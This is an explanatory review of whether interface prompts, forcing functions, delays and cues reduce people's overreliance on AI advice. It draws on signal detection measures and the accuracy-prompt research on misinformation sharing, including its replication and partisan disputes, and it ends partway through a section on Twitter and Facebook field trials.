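# Should AI interfaces make users stop and think before they rely on AI for high-stakes decisions?

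## What is overreliance on AI, and how can an interface make people think?

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and management study it because people now take AI advice in settings where mistakes can have serious consequences. Doctors have to decide whether to accept a diagnosis the AI suggests, lawyers whether to use the precedents it lists, and programmers whether to use the code it writes. Some designers want the software to make people think before they decide, for instance by asking a question or delaying the answer by half a minute. Any interface change made for that purpose is a reflection intervention.

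*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A programmer may distrust a coding assistant and still paste in its insecure code because it is late and the code runs. In one of the paper's examples, lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

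The opposite mistake is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, causing a patient's preventable death. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes.

| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
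| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that the user does not follow, so the two rates have different denominators.

### An example with 100 pieces of advice

Suppose a user has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 90 and wrong on 10. She follows the advice on 81 of the 90 and on 6 of the 10. Her underreliance is the share of right advice she rejects, 9/90 or 10%, and her overreliance is the share of wrong advice she follows, 6/10 or 60%. Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question always gives the right answer, so she gets 81 + 4 = 85 questions right.

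The designers then add a stern warning, which makes her more suspicious of all the AI's answers. She follows 63 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. Overreliance has halved to 30%, so the warning would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But underreliance has tripled to 30%, and she now gets only 70 questions right, because the warning prevented 3 mistakes and caused 18 new ones.

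| User | Right advice she follows (of 90) | Wrong advice she follows (of 10) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 81 | 6 | 10% | 60% | 85 |
| More suspicious | 63 | 3 | 30% | 30% | 70 |
| Better at spotting errors | 81 | 3 | 10% | 30% | 88 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 90 |

The bottom row is awkward for anyone who wants users to think harder. A user who never checks anything beats all the others. To do better than her, a user must catch more wrong answers than she throws away right ones, and right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one. One extra percentage point of underreliance therefore costs as many correct answers as nine points of overreliance. If the AI were right 99 times in 100, the ratio would be 99 to one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that errors also get harder to detect as systems improve, because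 the output looks more convincing. (All this counts every mistake as equally bad. A missed tumour can easily outweigh a good many needless second looks.)

Signal detection theory, a standard statistical treatment of detection tasks, separates what the warning changed from what it left alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that a user follows and $F$ the share of wrong advice that she follows, which is her overreliance. Then

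$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The number $d'$ measures discrimination, meaning how well she tells right advice from wrong. The number $c$ measures her general leaning: negative if she tends to accept, positive if she tends to reject. At the start the user in the example has a $d'$ of 1.03 and a $c$ of −0.77. After the warning her $d'$ is 1.05, practically the same, and her $c$ has moved to 0. The user who got better at spotting errors has a $d'$ of 1.81. So a reflection intervention succeeds when it raises $d'$. Lowering trust across the board only moves $c$, and whether that helps depends on how good the AI is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas for people who check AI-assisted work, with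 catching the errors and leaving correct content alone as separate goals.

Real users seem poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formula gives a $d'$ of only about 0.4.

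These figures also suggest that people are more stubborn than gullible, which conflicts with the usual complaint that they rely on AI too much. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) calls overreliance the most frequent error in the experimental literature. Part of the disagreement is probably due to which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the person and the AI disagreed, while the plain overreliance rate also includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) discusses this weakness in its review of the field's measures. About half of the 22 studies it covers used the plain rates, and the others used measures that depend on the person's answer before the advice.

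A single summary score can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations changed $c$, people's general tendency to follow the AI, and not $d'$, their ability to tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the push towards following the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

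A deeper objection to all of these rates is that they judge reliance by how each decision turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications for which the AI makes the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A banker who followed the AI both times relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although nothing distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, so that following the AI is appropriate whenever one should expect it to do better than the human. This seems clearly right for judging a single decision. Over many decisions, the outcome-based rates still show whether people can tell good advice from bad, which is what a designer needs to know. But the example implies that when nothing in a case indicates the AI is wrong, more thinking cannot lower overreliance without raising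 underreliance.

### What makes reliance high-stakes

These rates count a bad film recommendation and a wrong drug dose as one error each, but errors differ in how severe they are, whether they can be reversed, and who they harm. A user can fix a clumsy draft before sending it, but a surgeon cannot undo an operation. Someone who follows bad advice about their own savings bears the loss, whereas a doctor or a judge who follows bad advice harms a person who never saw the interface and could not check the advice.

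European law uses similar criteria. Before the European Commission adds a use of AI to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, *Article 7* requires it to weigh several criteria, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how far those people depend on the outcome, and how easily the harm could be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

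People do bring high-stakes work to chatbots. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from April and May 2026. An automated classifier scored each task on whether its effects were reversible, who would see the result, and how much damage an error could do. It rated 12% of tasks as high-stakes and another 44% as consequential. In legal and financial guidance, the high-stakes share was about 24%. The share of users who used the output unchanged fell from 21% on trivial tasks to 13% on high-stakes ones, which is some evidence that people take more care as the stakes rise, even without prompting. The 13% is not an overreliance rate, because nobody checked whether the output was right, and some users will have edited the text after leaving the chat.

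### Four families of reflection intervention

An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that draws attention to whether content is true, without identifying which content is false. For example, a social network might ask a user to judge the accuracy of one headline before she scrolls on.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that users must take before they can see or accept advice. For example, a diagnostic program might hide its suggestion until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis. The idea comes from medicine, where clinicians use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch their own errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

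A delay withholds the AI's advice for a fixed time. In one design by Buçinca and colleagues, users saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The researchers classed this as a kind of forcing function. Delays are arguably different from designs that require users to enter their own answer first, because a user can look at her phone during a delay but has to come up with some answer before she can enter one.

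A cue is a signal, such as "AI confidence: 60%," that appears beside the AI's advice and requires no response from the user.

The families differ a lot in friction, the extra time or effort that a design adds on purpose. Forcing functions and delays are almost entirely friction. A cue adds almost none, so it is easy to show but also easy to ignore.

### Why making people think might help

The usual rationale for making users stop and think is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (often called "System 1") from slow, deliberate, effortful thinking ("System 2"). In the common "default-interventionist" version, fast thinking produces an answer to nearly everything, and slow thinking only occasionally checks or overrules it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that AI users rely on a general impression of how good the AI is, because studying each recommendation and its explanation,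 as designers assume they will, takes effort. In their account, this leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A forced step at the moment of decision interrupts the habit and gives users a chance to think more slowly.

Psychologists have become less sure of this neat story. In *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, Türkoğlu and Demir (2026) describe a family of theories that differ on whether there are two separate systems at all. They also note that people sometimes use slow thinking to justify what they already believed. A user who pauses over an AI's answer may therefore use the time to find reasons to agree with it.

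In experiments on rethinking, people give a quick first answer and then get time to reconsider. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, few people switch answers, and the vast majority of those who end up with the analytical answer had given it the first time. If that carries over to AI advice, extra time alone will help few users who were about to accept an error.

In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) gave 249 people many choices that required combining several pieces of information. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking chose better. Yet the same model of the decision process fitted high and low scorers best, as if reflective people used the same process more consistently. This is a bigger problem for the theory that reflection uses a second system than for interface designers.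 Glöckner and Jekel also cite an earlier experiment in which telling people to deliberate improved their choices, and an interface could get that benefit even if there is no second system.

The main rival account is that overreliance is a choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often without being aware of it, and accept the AI's answer when checking does not seem worth the effort. Few people send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would hurt them. Checking can also be easy. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a user can trace it in seconds. If the AI gives a verdict on a long document, she may have to read the whole document to check it, and then she might as well have done the task herself.

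On this view, people should check more when checking gets easier or when a correct answer is worth more to them. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) offers some support: participants in a raised-stakes group took longer over AI-supported diagnoses than those in a low-stakes group. But extra time did less to help participants resist wrong advice when the stakes were high than when they were low.

The two accounts overlap, since a judgment about effort could determine when slow thinking starts. They differ on whether a user who skips a check has made a mistake. Dual-process theory suggests a lapse, and the natural remedy is to interrupt her. On the effort-and-benefit account, she may have been sensible, because most checks are a waste of time when the AI is right nine times in ten. The remedy is then to make checking easier, or to make sure that she feels the consequences of an error. Making her feel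 them is hardest when an error harms somebody else, such as a patient or a client, because the person who decides whether to check has less to lose.

People differ in their need for cognition, a personality measure of how much they enjoy and seek effortful thinking. It concerns motivation, so a clever person can score low. Ibrahim and colleagues list a low need for cognition among the traits that make overreliance more likely, and Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions helped high scorers more. A design could therefore improve the average result while giving the least help to the users who overrely most.

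## Do accuracy prompts improve what people share, and did the finding replicate?

The accuracy prompt is the best-tested reflection intervention, although nearly all the tests concern news on social media, not AI advice. The tests are still relevant because people about to share a false headline could often tell that it is false if they thought about it, and reflection interventions are based on the hope that people about to accept a wrong AI answer could do the same.

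### Why people share headlines they would not believe

*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out three possible reasons people share false news. They may mistakenly think the story is true. They may care less about accuracy than about something else, such as helping their political side. Or they may care about accuracy but not think of it while they scroll, because they are focused on their friends' approval and their politics. Simply reminding people about accuracy should help under this third explanation, called the inattention account, but not under the other two.

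Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe the idea as a "limited-attention utility model". In a simplified version, a user shares a headline when its total appeal $U$ is above zero:

$$U = a \, w_A A + w_P P$$

Here $A$ is how accurate she thinks the headline is, $P$ is how well it suits her politics, and the two weights $w$ are how much she cares about each. The term $a$ is 1 if she is thinking about accuracy and 0 if she isn't. Suppose she cares equally about both (each weight is 1), likes the politics of a headline ($P = 2$) and finds it implausible ($A = -3$). If she isn't thinking about accuracy, $U$ is 2 and she shares it. A prompt switches $a$ from 0 to 1, which lowers $U$ to −1, so she doesn't share it. The prompt wouldn't stop a confused user who finds the headline plausible ($A = 1$), or one who barely cares whether it is true ($w_A = 0.1$),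 because $U$ stays positive for both.

The first evidence for this account was a gap between what people believe and what they would share. Pennycook and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. The accuracy group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The sharing group said they would consider sharing true headlines only 6 points more often than false ones, and whether a headline suited their politics mattered about three times as much as whether it was true. One false headline announced the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans in the accuracy group rated it as accurate, but 51% of those in the sharing group said they would consider sharing it.

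When the researchers asked people how important it is to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important". That answer is weak evidence on its own, and the experiments with prompts are a better test, because few people would tell a researcher that they don't mind spreading falsehoods.

### The standard experiment

Participants in the treatment group first judge whether a single headline is accurate. The headline is unrelated to the ones that follow, and the researchers present the task as a pretest so that participants are unlikely to guess its purpose. A control group skips this step. All participants then see a series of true and false headlines formatted as Facebook posts and rate how likely they would be to share each one, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

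The main outcome is sharing discernment, the difference between how readily people share true and false headlines. Someone who would share 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones has a discernment of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A prompt that made people equally less willing to share true and false headlines would not raise discernment. The measure has a similar purpose to the $d'$ of signal detection theory but is cruder.

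Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, ran this experiment in March 2020 with 856 American users of Facebook or Twitter and 30 headlines about the pandemic. People in the control group were hardly more willing to share true headlines than false ones, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Among people who first judged the accuracy of one unrelated headline, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations. This difference, called sharing discernment, was therefore 2.8 times as large with the prompt ("nearly tripled", in the abstract's words).

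That description is correct, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it was. The gap between true and false headlines in the control group was so small that its true value could have been zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large, unstable ratio. On a scale from 0 (extremely unlikely to share) to 1 (extremely likely), the prompt added about 0.04 to the gap.

The 2021 paper by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues includes three similar survey experiments with political headlines. In the first two, with 727 and 780 participants, the prompt roughly doubled discernment (2.0 and 2.4 times). Prompted participants became less willing to share false headlines and stayed equally willing to share true ones. The third experiment had 1,268 participants, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. It also had a second control group, who judged whether a headline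 was funny. Judging humour had no detectable effect on sharing, so rating a headline beforehand is not enough on its own to produce the benefit.

In all three experiments, the prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had found least plausible (the correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.71, and the correlation in the COVID-19 experiment was 0.76). We would expect this pattern if prompted participants were relying on their own sense of what is true. It also means the prompt offers little protection against falsehoods that most people find convincing.

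Another experiment, with 710 participants, tried to measure how much each of the three explanations contributes. One group had to judge the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and colleagues then divided up the false headlines that the control group was willing to share. They attributed 51% to inattention, because the group that judged accuracy first shared that many fewer. They attributed another 33% to confusion, because people believed the headlines they shared. People shared the remaining 16% even though they had just rated them as inaccurate.

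The 51% may be too high. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to add that she would share it anyway, and the method would count her as inattentive. Even if the figure is right, a third of the problem is confusion, which a reminder can't fix. A study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), is consistent with this. Participants judged whether claims were true before rating their willingness to share them, and they were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged it.

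### The replication

The Center for Open Science, which promotes the checking of published research, invited a team at Cambridge to repeat the COVID-19 experiment as part of a large replication programme. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, kept the procedure and most of the headlines, and the original researchers replaced the outdated ones. Under sample-size rules set in advance, the first sample had to be large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the original size. If no effect appeared, the team had to recruit more people until the combined sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

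Among the first 701 people, the prompt had no detectable effect (p = 0.67). The team then recruited 882 more, and in the combined sample of 1,583 the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original study, so Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the effect as about half the original. The amount the prompt added to the gap between true and false headlines shrank slightly more, from 0.039 to 0.015.

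The first sample did not rule out a small effect. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.016 to 0.026, which includes the combined result of 0.015 but excludes the original 0.039. Testing the data twice raises the risk of a false positive, and the team did not correct for this. But the simplest correction for two tests halves the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the combined result's p-value of 0.017 is still below that. A separate Bayesian test gave weaker support, with the data only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did not. The effect is probably real, and the first study probably overestimated it.

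In an article for The Conversation, van der Linden and Roozenbeek write that a randomly chosen person who saw the prompt has about a 54% chance of making better sharing decisions than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. (The difference between the two groups in their paper, 0.10 standard deviations, implies a figure nearer 53%.) They add that an effect of this size could still be meaningful across millions of users. Both sides have a stake in whether prompts work, because van der Linden and Roozenbeek's own research favours a rival approach, which trains people to recognise manipulation, and Pennycook and Rand have spent years developing prompts.

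The replication also raised a question about how the prompt works. Before collecting data, the original team registered a prediction that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. In the 2020 results, discernment rose because people became more willing to share true headlines, and the published paper did not mention this departure from the prediction. In the replication and the 2021 experiments, the prompt reduced sharing of false headlines, as originally predicted. Roozenbeek and colleagues accept that the published analysis matched the registered plan, which focused on discernment. But they argue that it matters in practice whether the prompt reduces false sharing or increases true sharing, because a single viral false story can do serious harm that sharing more true stories does not stop.

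Several differences between the studies could explain why the effect was smaller the second time. The pandemic had gone on for longer, the control group was already better at separating true headlines from false ones, and the headlines and recruitment company had changed. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest inattentive survey-takers as another possibility, because in their data the effect disappeared among participants who passed all three attention checks. In an exploratory analysis, the effect also seemed to fade after the first few headlines.

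### Twenty experiments from one laboratory

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, responded with a meta-analysis that pooled 20 experiments their own group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control groups, from an average of 0.34 to about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had no significant effect on intentions to share true headlines.

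| Data | Participants | Increase in sharing discernment (scale from 0 to 1) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 headlines, 2020 | 856 | 0.039 | More sharing of true headlines |
| Political headlines, 2021, first experiment | 727 | 0.053 | Less sharing of false headlines |
| Political headlines, 2021, second experiment | 780 | 0.065 | Less sharing of false headlines |
| Political headlines, 2021, third experiment | 1,268 | 0.054 | Less sharing of false headlines |
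| Replication, first sample | 701 | 0.005 | None detected |
| Replication, both samples | 1,583 | 0.015 | Less sharing of false headlines |
| Pooled experiments, 2022 | 26,863 | 0.038 | Less sharing of false headlines |

The pooled experiments tested several kinds of prompt. In 14 experiments, participants judged a single headline. In others, they said how important accuracy was to them, learned that most people think it very important, watched a 30-second video, or read a few tips on spotting false news. Judging one headline reduced the sharing of false headlines by 8%, and repeating that prompt or combining it with others reduced it by 16.5%. The comparison is loose because different people took part in different experiments, but it suggests that more prompting works better.

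This was an internal meta-analysis, meaning that the researchers pooled only their own studies. An independent meta-analysis, in which outsiders collect whatever studies they can find, is prone to two biases. Journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments tend to go unpublished, and researchers may have tried several analyses and published only the one that worked. Pennycook and Rand could avoid both biases because they had every dataset. They included their 11 unpublished experiments and analysed all 20 experiments in the same way.

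The same group ran all 20 experiments, choosing the headlines, wording the questions and deciding how to present them. If the effect depends on one of those choices, pooling the studies will measure the effect more precisely but won't reveal the dependence. Only an outside team can find that out. Pennycook and Rand knew of one outside replication that met their criteria, the Cambridge one, and its effect was less than half as large as their average. They report that adding it to the pool made no meaningful difference, which is unsurprising for one study among 21. Only five of the 20 experiments had a registered analysis plan, and the meta-analysis had none, though Pennycook and Rand say they chose which studies to include before running it.

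The meta-analysis helps explain two puzzling results in the replication. Prompts worked less well where people were already good at separating true headlines from false ones, which supports the idea that the Cambridge control group left less room for improvement. But the estimated relationship accounts for only about a third of the shrinkage from the 2020 result. Pennycook and Rand also found a larger effect among attentive participants and none among those who failed most of the attention checks, while the Cambridge data showed the opposite pattern. Pennycook and Rand's result is more believable, because someone who does not read the prompt can hardly respond to it, and the difference in the Cambridge data was not statistically significant.

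Prompts also worked better for people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, much as forcing functions did for people with a high need for cognition. The prompts still had some effect on people who got every question on the test wrong.

### The dispute about conservatives

A prompt that worked only on Democrats would be of limited use against misinformation in the United States, where studies have found that conservatives share more of it. In the first two political experiments of 2021, the prompt had raised discernment more among Democrats (by 0.069) than among Republicans (by 0.035). The Cambridge team found a significant effect only among Democrats. But the difference between the parties was not itself significant (p = 0.28), so the team could not conclude that the prompt worked differently for the two groups.

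In 2022 Steve Rathje, Sander van der Linden and colleagues wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on conservatives. Pennycook and Rand's group disagreed, and the two sides agreed to an adversarial collaboration. In such a collaboration, researchers with clashing theories try to resolve their conflict by designing studies together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

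The result was *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered analysis of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The two teams could not agree on one correct analysis, so they ran 70, varying how they measured party or ideology, which participants they excluded and which prompts they counted. Van der Linden's side expected the prompt to work less well for Republicans and considered the critical test to be the experiments in which people judge a single headline. Pennycook's side considered all 70 analyses critical.

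Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the effect was significantly smaller than among Democrats or liberals. The single-headline experiments showed a party difference, as van der Linden's side had predicted, but whether it appeared depended on other choices in the analysis. Prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by between 3.3% and 14.6% among Republicans and between 7.6% and 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis (Fleischman, 2024, *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing*).

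Both sides now accept that prompts have some effect on Republicans, so neither still holds the strong form of the "little to no effect" claim. They disagree on whether the effect is smaller for Republicans. Pennycook told Fleischman that this remains "pretty ambiguous" and that any difference would be hard to detect. Fleischman was writing for Cornell, Pennycook's university, and quotes nobody from the other side. The overlapping ranges and the even split among the analyses fit a modest difference at least as well as no difference.

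All 70 results were positive, but they came from analysing the same people in 70 different ways. The pool is so close in size to the 2022 one that it presumably consists largely of the same experiments. The collaboration makes the analysis more trustworthy, because a hostile team helped to design it, but it adds little independent data.

### Is sharing a habit?

Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood offered a different explanation in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (2023). They argued that frequent users share automatically, out of habit, and that reminding them of accuracy does little to change this. If they are right, prompts barely affect the people who share the most misinformation. In one of their experiments, the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 39% of the false headlines shared.

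That experiment had 839 participants and 16 headlines. Half of the participants judged the accuracy of all 16 before saying which they would share, and the other half did the tasks in the reverse order. Participants who judged accuracy first were more discerning about what they would share. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that judging accuracy first did not help the most habitual sharers.

Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025), from a project that re-examines published psychology, found that this conclusion does not follow from the data. The statistical test showed no sign that the benefit of judging accuracy first depended on the strength of a person's habit (p = 0.72). The result would have been the same if everyone had improved by the same large amount. Habitual sharers were less discerning than other people both with and without the prompt, and Ceylan and colleagues read this gap as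 evidence that the prompt had not worked on habitual sharers.

Clearer Thinking also found that one of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news, that the researchers had not screened out careless respondents, and that the main analysis was not the one they had registered. The paper compared strong habitual sharers with "weak" ones whose habit scores would have to be below the lowest possible score. Clearer Thinking had considered repeating the experiment but decided against it because the claims were too unclear to test, so this was a reanalysis, not a failed replication. The original researchers dispute how serious the problems are.

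People may still share out of habit, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that prompts fail for those who do. The Twitter field trial in the 2021 paper suggests that prompts can work for them, since the prompt improved the quality of quick retweets but not of posts that users wrote themselves. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that habitual sharers respond to a reminder in a survey, where they have to consider every headline in turn, but scroll past the same reminder on their phones.

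### Intentions and behaviour

Participants in these surveys said whether they would share a headline but didn't actually share it, so they had no friends watching and no likes to gain. Pennycook and colleagues defended the method in 2020 by pointing out that the headlines survey participants are more willing to share also get more shares on Twitter. This shows that the surveys can identify popular headlines, but a prompt that lowers stated intentions by 10% could still lower actual sharing by less, because people may find it easier to change what they tell a researcher than what they do.

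Their other, better defence is that the prompt is subtle. Participants are unlikely to connect one unrelated headline with the task that follows, so the desire to please the researcher should affect both groups about equally. This defence applies to the single-headline prompt but not to the more explicit prompts in the meta-analysis, such as telling participants that most people think it very important to share only accurate news.

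The surveys also contain far more false news than a normal feed, with usually half the headlines false. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, a 2024 experiment, varied the proportion of false posts and found that prompting still worked when they were rare. But its prompt was much more explicit than the standard one. Participants read that spreading misinformation is wrong, were asked to consider accuracy, and then judged a false headline. The researchers chose this wording because the effects of accuracy prompts are typically "small to very small" and they wanted an effect large enough to study.

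### Attention without skill

Accuracy prompts give people no new information or ability, which is van der Linden and Roozenbeek's main objection to them. They prefer inoculation, which shows people common manipulation techniques, such as those used by fake news producers, before they encounter them in real life. Their team has built online games for this purpose, including *Bad News*.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two approaches improved how well people judge what is true only when used together. A prompt can still improve what people share by getting them to use the judgment they already have, so this result does not contradict the earlier experiments. It suggests that people need both a way of recognising falsehoods and a reminder to use it.

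This matters for AI advice, where the user usually has to judge whether an answer is right. In the first political experiment of 2021, people rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Whatever the exact percentages were, a gap that large implies a $d'$ of at least 1.5. The gap between true and false headlines in their sharing decisions was only 6 points, which implies a $d'$ of under 0.2 at any plausible rate of sharing. Participants could tell true headlines from false ones but barely used that ability when deciding what to share, so a prompt could draw on it. For AI advice, the $d'$ from Berger and colleagues' data was only about 0.4. Inattention may partly explain that low figure too, and disagreements between a person and an AI are probably harder cases than average. But if users often can't recognise an AI's error even when they look for it, a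 reminder to look will help them less than it helped people sharing headlines.

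## Do prompts to think work outside the laboratory, and how fast does the effect fade?

Researchers have tested prompts to think on Twitter, on Facebook and in doctors' practices, recording what people did and not just what they said they would do. Most of the prompts changed behaviour. The changes were small on social media and large among doctors, but most of the change among doctors disappeared within a year of the prompt's removal.

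### A private message on Twitter

Pennycook and colleagues (2021) also ran an experiment with 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The researchers sent each user a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. They did not expect most people to reply, so they worded the message's first line to bring accuracy to mind on its own.

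They randomised the date on which each user got the message (a stepped-wedge design), so on any day they could compare users who had just received it with those still waiting. They measured the quality of the news sites that users linked to in the next 24 hours. On the fact-checkers' scale from 0 to 1, Infowars scores 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93.

The users' average before the message was 0.34. The message raised it by 4.8% on days when users posted, or by 2.1% counting days without posts. The 4.8% rise is about 0.016 on the scale, which a user could achieve by replacing one Breitbart link with a New York Times link in every 50 or so news links. Pennycook and colleagues also report that sharing discernment was 2.8 times as high after the message, but the starting point was again close to zero. The gap between mainstream and untrustworthy links widened by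 0.059 links per user per day, or one link every 17 days.

The researchers analysed the data in 192 ways and found a significant benefit in 82% of them, so the result does not depend on one favourable choice of method. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the message worked, because no group received a message about something else, and an unexpected question from a stranger might make anyone more careful about what they post. Scoring whole sites is also crude. Before the message, fake news sites accounted for only 0.9% of the news links and hyperpartisan sites for 45.7%, so the experiment mostly measured a shift from partisan outlets to mainstream ones.

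### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested a method that platforms could use on everyone. Researchers at Meta ran the Facebook trial in early 2023 with 33 million American users. Over three weeks, they replaced an average of 3.2 ads per treated user with accuracy prompts, such as tips on thinking critically before sharing. The control group saw ordinary ads in the same slots. A post counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's classifier had flagged it.

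In the hour after the first prompt, the proportion of users who shared any misinformation was 1.8% lower than in the control group. Most people share none in a typical week, and the prompt had no detectable effect on them. Among the 2.1 million who had shared some in the week before the trial, the proportion was 2.6% lower than in the control group.

These are relative figures, and the absolute ones are tiny. Within the hour, 2.19% of recent sharers in the control group (23,318 of 1,064,781) shared misinformation again, compared with 2.13% in the treatment group (22,684 of 1,063,530). Facebook had to show the prompt to about 1,750 recent sharers to prevent one from sharing misinformation in the next hour. For users in general, the number was about 26,000. Only an enormous trial can detect an effect this small, and statistical significance in such a trial is little evidence that the effect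 matters.

An academic team that included Pennycook and Rand ran the Twitter experiments in 2021 and 2022. Three of them involved 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, posts about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against COVID-19 rules. The team bought ads that reached users about three times a day for 8 to 22 days. People assigned to the ads shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group, but only about 60% of them saw an ad. If the ads had no effect on the rest, the reduction among those who saw one was 6.3%. The abstract's "3.7% to 6.3%" therefore combines two estimates and is not a margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.7% estimate runs from about 1% to 6%.

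The absolute effect of a 6.3% fall depends on how much someone shares. A user who shares one low-quality post a day would share about 15 in 16 days instead of 16, after seeing nearly 50 ads. Lin and colleagues argue that small changes can add up, because when one person doesn't share a post, her followers can't pass it on. That is plausible for social media, although the evidence comes from computer simulations. It is less relevant to AI advice, because preventing one doctor's mistake doesn't usually prevent anyone else's.

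The Twitter result is also less secure than the headline figure suggests. A fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared low-quality links, found no effect. When the researchers pooled all four, the fall was 0.8% and not statistically significant. Leaving out the fourth makes sense, since the Facebook trial also found no effect on people who hadn't recently shared misinformation, but the team settled how to combine the experiments only after collecting all the data. In the Canadian experiment they counted protest hashtags, which measure support for a protest at least as much as belief in falsehoods. (With links to low-quality sites as the outcome there too, the pooled fall was 2.4% and still significant.)

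It is unclear whether the ads made people more discerning. The proportion of users' retweets that linked to low-quality sites did not detectably change, and the team had preregistered this test for two of the three experiments. Lin and colleagues prefer to compare the number of low-quality posts, which fell, with the number of other posts, which hardly changed. Those two effects differed significantly, but only just (p = 0.04).

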